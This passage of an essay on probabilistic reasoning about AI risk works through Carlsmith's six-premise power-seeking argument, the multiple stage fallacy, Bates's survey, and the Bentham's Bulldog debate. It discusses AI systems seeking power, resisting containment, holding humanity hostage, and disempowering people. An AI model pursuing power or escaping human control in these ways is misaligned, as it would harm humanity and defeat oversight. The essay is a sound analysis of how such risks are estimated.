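In both cases her doubt moves her estimate 40% of the way from the argument's figure to her fallback. (Kahneman and Tversky's estimate for the manuscript similarly lay between the expert's impression and the average for its class.) The correction is towards zero only if the fallback is zero. A critic who finds a flaw in the researcher's argument and concludes that AI is safe has assumed a very low fallback, usually without defending it. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a takeover might have a fallback of 95%, and her doubts about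 the argument would raise her total from 90% to 92%.

So the minister has to defend her 10% fallback as well. She can't simply reuse her credence from before she heard the argument, because the right fallback depends on how the argument fails. If it fails because trained systems don't pursue goals at all, other arguments for a takeover probably fail too, and her fallback should be low. But if the researcher was only wrong about which company would lose control first, her fallback should stay high. The fallback also matters more when the argument is weaker. If she thought the argument only 10% likely to be sound, fallbacks of 10% and 30% would give her totals of 18% and 36%.

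### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for instance an asteroid with a certain position, speed and mass. The calculations then get a number out of the model. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then:

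P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

P(C) stands alone because someone can do a sum correctly whether or not the model behind it is any good.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old is an example of a failed theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

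The researcher's takeover argument contains hardly any calculation, so the minister's doubts are about its theory and model. She might be 80% confident that highly capable systems tend to seek resources and, if so, 75% confident that the researcher has applied this theory correctly to the systems that companies will build. She would then be 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% confident that both the theory and its application are right.

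There is some evidence about how often scientific arguments go wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in a large database, but one statistical model implied that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in roughly 11% of their statistical results.

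None of these figures comes from a sample of risk assessments. Most of the mistakes in the two journals were rounding or transcription errors, which often don't change a paper's conclusion. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that any long technical argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw. Arguments about future AI have no retraction record, and nobody can test their models against the systems they describe, so their failure rate is probably higher than that of published science, though how much higher is a guess.

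### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or convert the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and haven't destroyed the Moon or stars.

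Physicists had used an elaborate version of this argument in 1999 for an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument in their paper had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

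The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite the episode to show that expert safety arguments can contain serious flaws. But the conclusion held despite the flaw, so the episode is also a reason to think that P(X given not-A) can be very low.

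In "Probing the Improbable", Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how low the probability of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be if the argument for its safety were flawed. If we were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought was generous to the argument. The probability of disaster given a flawed argument would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed a substantive argument that nobody had given, and they called for further analysis.

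Nobody had given an argument for a higher figure either. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, expected deaths are 65,000 if the fallback is 10% and 65 if it is 0.01%. The LHC has since run without harming the Earth, but we would have expected that whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce the doubt. A 2008 safety analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made three arguments. They first argued, from several different theories, that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. If that was wrong, the black holes should also keep their electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If the black holes were stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will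 last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

Some people objected that the method would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The minister can't use this reply to dismiss AI risk unless she thinks the proposed mechanisms are as implausible as a pencil destroying the world.

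### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives a less technical version of the same idea. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside the argument also allows for the chance that the model is wrong, perhaps because someone made a programming error or switched the candidates' names. If the model is 99% likely to be sound, and the incumbent has an even chance if it isn't, the incumbent's overall chance is about 99.5%.

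Alexander argues that any weakness in the model should move him closer to 50%, where he would be without it, even though a correct model could just as easily have given an even higher probability. He makes an exception for Bob's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players, because he would start at one in a billion for any player, and a rigged draw is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. A commenter on the post disagreed, since you might have misheard "million" as "billion". Even a 1% chance of that would make Bob about eleven times as likely to win.

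Alexander's most extreme case is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and took these as the odds that God had made it. The arithmetic may well have been right, but evolution doesn't assemble cells at random, so the number had almost nothing to do with the question. Alexander adds that if you are only 99% sure an argument against something is sound, it can lower your probability by at most a factor of 100. This holds if you would keep your starting probability were the argument unsound. Someone who began at one in a thousand could go no lower than one in 100,000.

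The commenters' best objections were about that fallback. One argued that doubt about the physics should make the LHC look safer, because the theory that led people to suggest tiny black holes might form also predicts that they evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, they probably don't form at all. Others worried that readers would use the post to raise the probability of any unlikely claim, such as the existence of God, from very small to moderately small. That would misuse the formula, because a flaw in the argument against a claim only returns the claim to its fallback probability, which may be tiny if nothing else supports it.

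One can also doubt the argument itself too much. *Infinite Certainty* (de Blanc, 2008) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that nobody could be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime, because anyone who made 10,000 independent statements of that sort would get more than one wrong. That error rate is plausible for people working quickly in their heads, but someone who has divided 53 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and checked her work on a calculator belongs to a group that makes fewer such mistakes.

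### Doubting the doubt

If the minister should doubt the argument, she should presumably also question how much she doubts it. She may have misjudged both the 60% and the chance that she misjudged it. One commenter compared this to checking a map for errors, which requires a better map that can have errors of its own.

Much of this further doubt doesn't change the minister's estimate of the risk. Suppose she can't decide whether the argument's chance of being sound is 40% or 80%, and gives each equal weight. The first would put the risk at 42% and the second at 74%, which average to 58%, the same as before. Her uncertainty about the 60% changes the estimate only if she thinks the figure is more likely to be too high than too low, or the reverse.

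The regress is more dangerous if every round of doubt moves her credence in the same direction. If she moves another 40% of the way to her fallback each time, her 58% becomes 39%, then 27%, and eventually almost 10%, so even a very good argument would end up with almost no influence. If each doubt is instead half the size of the one before (40%, then 20%, then 10%), her credence settles near 41%. The argument keeps some influence only if the doubts shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite.

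But she should apply a second discount only if she has thought of a way for the argument to fail that her 60% left out. Otherwise she is counting the same doubt twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with other people's numbers. If the researcher has already lowered his 90% to 58% before reporting it, and the minister discounts it again, she will get 39%. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay from the effective altruism community, proposes a distinction that can help to avoid this, between a person's credence "by my lights" (0.8, for example) and her credence "all things considered" (0.6), which allows for what her peers think. The essay recommends publishing the first, so that readers can make their own adjustments.

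Ord and colleagues allowed for the chance that their own paper was wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and we should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The average is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate. When a tiny probability is averaged with a much larger one, the result depends mostly on the larger one unless it is given almost no weight.

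The formula can't include some doubts, such as doubt about probability theory itself. Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Doubts this general apply to every method of reaching a credence, so they give the minister no reason to raise her credence rather than lower it. Her specific doubts about her own reliability are different, because she may have evidence about them.

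### One long chain or many weak considerations

Even after this correction, an uncertain argument can dominate a decision if the claimed stakes are high enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.5 billion people amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defends limiting how much such an argument can count.

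Sequence thinking, in his terms, means putting everything into a single model, making a best guess at each part, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, working out which option looks best from each, and limiting the weight of each perspective according to how robust it is. A perspective is robust if its conclusion would probably stay the same after more information and thought.

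He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves her estimate for the vaccines twice. She then cuts her estimate for space research by 95% because it is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This divides the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by 4, so if the space estimate began more than 2,000 times as high, she still favours space research. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one weak point in favour of space research, and the expert opinion and track record outweigh it. She gives an argument that a cause is 100,000 times as important no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as important.

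One of Karnofsky's reasons for a fixed limit on strange conclusions is that a single missing or badly guessed number can ruin a long calculation. Another is that good forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust one that disagrees wildly with the rest. He also imagines a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height would have enormous benefits. Any discount this person applies for the chance that he is wrong comes from the same impaired judgment, so a fixed limit protects him better. The forecasting evidence is the most concrete of these reasons, but it comes from fields such as politics and finance, where forecasters find out whether they were right. It is less clear that a fixed limit improves decisions about unprecedented events.

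The commenter Robert Wiblin described a case where the cap seems wrong. Suppose the space charity already has the top score for importance when astronomers discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. A cluster thinker would change nothing. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but that its failures come mostly when the stakes are highest. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried that "this would be rude" and "this would break company policy" could together outweigh "this might cause a nuclear meltdown". Karnofsky replied that the cap depends on how uncertain an argument is, so a moderately certain argument that something is very important can matter a lot. He did not think that changing nothing in the universe case was necessarily a mistake.

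Under such a cap, researchers who want the minister to take AI risk more seriously should make their case more robust instead of claiming that more is at stake. Karnofsky, for example, says he resisted some people's views about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying because they looked like naive chains of logic, but gave them more weight once he learned how thoroughly people had investigated them. He thinks sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism, and that the world needs more of it, but that cluster thinking is better for the final decision.

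### Many arguments for one conclusion

If many weak considerations can outweigh one strong one, having many arguments for AI risk should strengthen the case for it. Some critics see this variety as a weakness. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. *Against doom and pause AI*, a reading list on LessWrong, summarises an essay by the blogger 1a3orn as saying that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because they accept any particular argument.

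Several arguments support a conclusion better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose five arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk is 90% if any of them is sound and 10% if none is. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the risk is 64%. If they all depend on the same doubtful step, such as the claim that trained systems will have long-term goals, they succeed or fail together and the risk is 26%. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about models. A slight variation of a model you already have adds very little information, but a simple average would count it as a whole new model.

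The critics' suspicion is strongest when people have looked for arguments on one side only. If a community would have come up with five arguments for doom whether or not the danger was real, the existence of those five arguments has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The minister would still have to read them, because people with a motive to find arguments sometimes find good ones. The suspicion also applies to optimists, whether they expect training to give AI systems good goals or expect people to keep control of systems with bad ones.

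Having many arguments also makes it easier to rationalise. Helen Toner, another commenter, noticed that a cluster thinker can look like someone who produces a new argument whenever an old one is refuted. Beckstead worried about doing this himself, since with ten arguments for a view he could dismiss each refutation by pointing to the other nine. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one does badly. In the example with five independent arguments, refuting one should lower the risk from 64% to 57%. If all five shared a step, refuting that step would lower it to 10%. If someone accepts a refutation and her credence doesn't move at all, she probably wasn't relying on that argument.

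## Splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities

An argument is less likely to succeed the more steps it needs, though further independent arguments for its conclusion make that conclusion more probable. If an argument needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. People disagree about whether this arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

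### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) multiplies probabilities in this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a much-discussed report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and his credence in each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

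| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
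| 5. This will grow until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a short reason for each figure. Premise 2 could fail, for example, if collections of specialised systems can do most of the work without any of them planning like an agent. He was unsure about premise 3 because tests might reveal most problems before deployment. For premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

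Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five by ten points increases the product from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he revised that estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in the report which premises had changed, but eight extra points on each of the first five would have been enough to raise the product above 10%.

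### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that splitting a claim into stages can make almost anything look improbable, and he calls this the multiple stage fallacy. An alignment researcher quotes his account in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Yudkowsky says that people judging a late stage don't update far enough on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They also prefer middling probabilities to very high ones and overlook routes to the conclusion that skip a stage.

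In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his chance of winning the nomination about 2%. Trump won it, though one surprise doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. The better criticism is that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be well above 50%.

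Suppose there are three jars of jelly beans, one all red, one all green and one all blue. Someone picks a jar at random and draws 100 beans from it. Before she starts, each bean has a one-in-three chance of being blue. Multiplying those 100 chances together gives a decimal with 47 zeros after the point, but this treats the draws as independent, and they aren't. If the first bean is blue, she has the blue jar and the other 99 are certain to be blue, so the chance of 100 blue beans is one third.

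The steps in an argument about AI are less closely connected than this, but they can share causes. Suppose the minister thinks the pessimists and the optimists are equally likely to be right about AI. Each of three steps towards a catastrophe independently has an 80% chance of happening if the pessimists are right, and a 20% chance if the optimists are. Each step is then 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%. If the first step happens, the pessimists are probably right, so she should raise her probability for the second step to 68%. If that happens too, she should raise her probability for the third to 76%.

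Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that they are hard to control, but it would also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith considered both effects for premise 5. He thought things would look dire by then, but that the world might still "get its act together".

The preference for middling probabilities causes larger errors as the number of steps grows. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. Someone who thinks no one should be more than 90% confident about the future would give each step 90%, and so give the conclusion 35%. With twenty such steps, she would get 12% when the right answer is 82%.

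Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound even if each probability is right. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, scientists might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet his definition of APS might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks it is much higher.

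How much a bypass adds to the total depends on how likely the step is to fail. Carlsmith's figures give a 13% chance that APS systems will be possible but the incentives to build them won't be strong. Even if the risk in that case were as high as it is with strong incentives, about 10%, it would add only 1.3 points to the total. The same figures give a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and premise 3 is false, so a 5% risk in that case would add 1.6 points. Nothing can bypass premise 5, because AI can't take control from humanity without disempowering it. So someone who thinks the total should be 50% can't reach that figure by adding bypasses for premise 2, and would probably have to dispute Carlsmith's credences.

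### Why people still split arguments

These errors don't make multiplication wrong. The product rule for two claims extends to three or more:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so anyone who thinks a product is too low has to say which factor is too low or which route to the conclusion it leaves out. An accusation of the multiple stage fallacy is a reason to check the factors, but the check may find nothing wrong.

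An estimate made without splitting a claim into steps still depends on every step. Someone who says that AI takeover has a 30% chance is committed to a 30% chance that all the necessary events will happen, and she may never have asked how many there are. Carlsmith points out that some conclusions do depend on many conditions, and that a bias in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better. People who don't split claims can also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts.

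Carlsmith tried to check his answer by restating the argument with three premises. He again gave 65% to the first, that APS systems will be possible. He gave 35% to the premise that making them safe will be difficult, a little lower than before because he was no longer assuming strong incentives, and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, for a product of 4.6%. He also wrote versions in which every premise is a way for things to go well, which imply a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He doubted that the exercise removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises. He had also tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so the agreement between versions isn't independent evidence that they are right.

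### How the form of the split changes the answer

A better test would give different versions of a question to different people. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler did this in 1994 with questions unrelated to AI. In one experiment, people gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged three separate categories that together cover the same deaths, and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

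Tversky and Koehler explained such results with support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. If A and B are the only two possibilities, and s(A) and s(B) are their support, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways A could happen brings more evidence to mind, which raises s(A) and A's judged probability, even though the event is the same.

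If a catastrophe requires six premises to all be true, there are six ways for it not to happen. Support theory suggests that a chain like Carlsmith's will make catastrophe seem less likely, and that a list of ways for AI to go wrong will make it seem more likely. If someone lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance of at least one is 47%. If the right figure for each were 2%, it would be 11%. So a pessimist who distrusts Carlsmith's chain should be just as wary of the argument that AI is dangerous because so many things could go wrong. It isn't clear which error is more common in discussions of AI risk.

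### Bates's distribution and its mean

Some evidence on this comes from a survey by Bates, a health economist who was arguing for a different conclusion. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They answered questions about a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone would build artificial general intelligence, had no 2070 deadline, and excluded cases where people deliberately set an AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, while the average answer when Bates asked for the risk directly was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying the steps gave a lower risk in both cases, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth for the whole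 group and a quarter for the experts, and the sample was small.

Bates thought that both numbers were too high because they left out people's uncertainty about each step, so Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by separately picking a random answer to every question and multiplying the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more.

The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%, and a fifth answer of 10% reduces that to 1.3%. A fifth answer of 100% would leave it at 13%. Bates reported a risk of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. A geometric mean is much less sensitive than an ordinary average to a few high-risk results among many low ones. The ordinary average was "perhaps around 15%".

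For a decision about a single event, the ordinary average is the right summary. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 80%. Her probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.1%. That is above her 5% threshold, so she should adopt the safety rule, which has a 90% chance of losing her 4.9 units and a 10% chance of gaining her 75. The geometric mean, which Bates calculated using odds, would be about 0.2%, and if she used it she would reject the rule.

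Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when plausible estimates imply there should be many. To explain the paper, Bates quotes an example from Alexander in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The average misleads here because it is the expected number of civilisations, while the question is whether there are any. The chance that there are any is 50%, which is the average of 100% and 0%. Each result in the AI simulations is already a probability of the event people care about, so averaging the results gives the overall probability of that event.

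Another problem is that the simulations mix answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of three steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 73% and 0.1%, which average to 36.5%. But if a computer picks the answer for each step at random from either person, the results average only 12.5%, because most of them combine answers from both people. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may well also think it will be hard to contain, for the same reasons. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated like this, and that it assumes a survey of people interested in AI risk is a reliable guide to the risk.

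Bates's advice to look at the whole distribution is still useful. If the minister's 8.1% comes from a probably safe world and a possibly terrible one, she should pay to find out which one she is in, just as she should have paid for a study of her two advisers. Bates thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. Bates didn't regard 1.6% as a small risk, and compared it to a doctor's warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried that chance of death.

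### Bentham's Bulldog and his critic

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and disagreed. He listed five things that could save us and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it had failed:

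- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- a 70% chance that researchers find better methods that do
- a 60% chance that an AI does something alarming early on and people shut the dangerous systems down
- a 20% chance that a superintelligent AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. That is his credence that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, a risk he considers appallingly high. He gives a separate 8% to similar disasters in which people misuse AI.

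Bentham's Bulldog expected someone to accuse him of the multiple stage fallacy. He replied that he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's forecast was different because a candidate who got through the first three stages would very likely get through the rest, whereas misaligned AI systems that had given no warning might still fail to kill everyone.

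Bentham's Bulldog defended his middling figures by taking the outside view on each step. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues that this makes no sense for a step deep inside an imagined sequence of events, and that saying "given that the earlier steps failed" isn't the same as imagining that they did. It gives the example of someone who divides the next century into years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds reasonable for each, including 2093, about which she knows nothing. She would conclude that there is a 63% chance of everyone dying. She makes the same mistake, but it makes doom look likely because she has split up survival instead of catastrophe.

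The critic also lists routes that the five stages leave out. One rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if nearly all the others were well behaved, or people might gradually lose influence to AI without any system attacking them. He also objects to counting a possible worldwide ban as a reason for low risk, when the book was written to argue for one. He has a point about how people will use the number, but assuming that someone does build superintelligent AI only raises Bentham's Bulldog's estimate from 2.6% to 2.9%.

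Conditioning each step on the earlier ones matters more. If ordinary training had failed to make superintelligent AI safe, that would suggest that alignment is difficult in general, and perhaps that people had ignored warnings. If this reduced Bentham's Bulldog's confidence in better methods from 70% to 40%, and in a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, his total risk estimate would triple to 7.8%. His critic thinks that Bentham's Bulldog's own views should put him closer to Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable" and has put the risk from AI at about 10%.

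But correcting the method isn't enough to make anyone nearly certain. To be 90% confident that all five safeguards will fail, a person has to be about 98% confident, on average, that each will fail given that the others did. Bentham's Bulldog is right that this requires a strong argument at every step. His critic, who doesn't claim that the book provides one, says that the book's thesis is that everyone would die, and that a non-expert who reads a single book on such a subject shouldn't end up as confident as its authors.

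Their biggest disagreement is about the 70% for ordinary training. Bentham's Bulldog cites the friendliness of current AI models as evidence. The critic thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that they only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. In private, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that "lacking in agency" described the models better than "nice". With the two reductions above, lowering the 70% to 10% would bring his total to 23%. No rule for multiplying probabilities can settle whether to lower it. Part of the dispute also turned out to be about words. Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly) to mean current alignment methods in general, and his critic had taken it literally.

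### A procedure for splitting a claim

Someone splitting a claim can guard against most of these errors by working in a sensible order. Suppose the minister wants to estimate the chance that AI systems will take control from humanity by 2060.

1. Define the claim, and estimate it directly before splitting it. The minister decides what would count as taking control, and writes down 15%.

2. Split the claim only where different evidence bears on different parts, and merge any steps that would probably succeed or fail together. She uses three steps: companies build systems capable of taking over, those systems turn out to want power, and people fail to stop them.

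3. For each step, imagine that the earlier ones have happened and write down the likeliest explanation before choosing a number. She settles on 70%, 40% and 30%, which multiply to 8.4%.

4. Ask how the claim could come true if a step failed, and add that probability. She thinks that capable systems with no desire for power might still take over by accident 2% of the time. They have a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of existing, so this adds 0.8 points, for a total of 9.2%. (This is the formula for unsound arguments again, with a fallback for the step that fails.)

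5. Split the claim the other way. She lists the routes by which AI could take over, estimates each, and sees whether the total is very different. If it is, the form of the question is probably influencing her answer.

6. Compare the result with the direct estimate, and find the step that would reconcile them. To get back to 15%, she would have to raise the last step from 30% to about 50%. She should then ask herself whether she really expects people to stop such systems 70% of the time or only half the time. She shouldn't assume that the calculation is right just because it has more parts.

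7. Try low and high figures for each step, alone and together. Her low figures are 60%, 25% and 20%. None of them alone would bring the total below her 5% threshold for adopting the safety rule, but all three together would reduce it to 3.9%.

If the low figures all depend on one doubt, such as whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, she should consider them together, because they will probably be right or wrong together. She should report the steps along with her overall estimate, so that an adviser who disagrees with one step can replace it and recalculate.

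## What analogies, counting arguments, scenarios and thought experiments can support

The minister gave a 40% chance to her second step, that capable AI systems would seek power. She had no such systems to examine, so she had to rely on comparisons with evolution, counts of possible goals, imagined cases and stories about the next few years. Arguments like these can be very persuasive, so she needs some idea of how much confidence they justify.

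### A test for persuasive arguments

A decision-maker can ask how likely it is that someone would have found an equally persuasive argument if the conclusion were false. Suppose an adviser brings her an argument she can't fault. She thinks a clever person looking for such an argument would have had a 90% chance of finding one if the conclusion were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If her credence in the conclusion was 10%, her odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and her credence rises only to about 14%. If the chance of finding one for a false conclusion were only 5%, the ratio would be 18 and her credence would rise to about 67%.

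If the adviser searches and finds no good argument, her credence should fall to 2.7%, because on the same figures that outcome had a 10% chance if the conclusion is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Someone who raises her credence a lot whenever she hears a good argument should be willing to lower it when people have looked hard for one and failed.

The 60% is a guess, but the minister can improve it by trying to write an equally persuasive argument for the opposite conclusion. If that takes her only an afternoon, 60% is probably too low. A mathematical proof passes this test easily, because it is extremely hard to write a convincing proof of something false. She can also ask whether anything could have counted against the argument, such as a measurement or a prediction that someone wrote down in advance.

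### Analogies and reference classes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because the energy in sugar helped them reproduce. Some of their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the desire for sweetness but provide almost no energy. Selection for reproduction had produced creatures that wanted sweetness. Training also selects AI systems for their results, so it might produce systems that want something other than what their developers rewarded.

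This is good evidence against the claim that a system must want whatever its training rewards, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. It is much weaker evidence about how often training goes wrong. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy without offering a theory that data could refute. Dog breeding is another possible analogy. Breeders also selected animals for their behaviour, and the dogs they produced mostly like people. They could watch each dog and decide whether to breed from it, whereas natural selection involves no intention or inspection. AI developers are more like breeders in this respect, because they can test a system, change what they reward and train it again. Unlike a dog, though, an AI system may understand how it is being trained.

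An analogy shows only that something is possible unless someone identifies which feature of the original case produced the result and shows that AI training shares it. The sweetener story is weak evidence about systems that people check constantly if the result depended on nobody checking what the creatures wanted. It is stronger evidence if the result depended on two desires leading to the same behaviour until the environment changed, because that could happen to an AI system however often people tested it.

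Reference classes look more rigorous because they come with frequencies, but how much weight to give each class is still a matter of judgement. Suppose the minister counts 200 past technologies and finds that two (1%) escaped their makers' control. She also counts 20 encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, and finds that eight (40%) ended in disaster for the weaker side. Both counts are invented for illustration. If she gives 90% of the weight to the first class, her estimate is 4.9%, just below her 5% threshold for adopting the safety rule. If she weights the classes equally, her estimate is 20.5%, and she adopts the rule.

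Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "Taboo 'Outside View'" proposed replacing the term "outside view" for a related reason. He thought people had stretched it to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for other people's biases, and even distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The evidence for starting from the frequency in a well-defined class doesn't support every loose comparison called an "outside view". The minister can name her method, choose her classes before she looks up their frequencies, and report the estimate from each one.

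### Whether AI is too different for precedent

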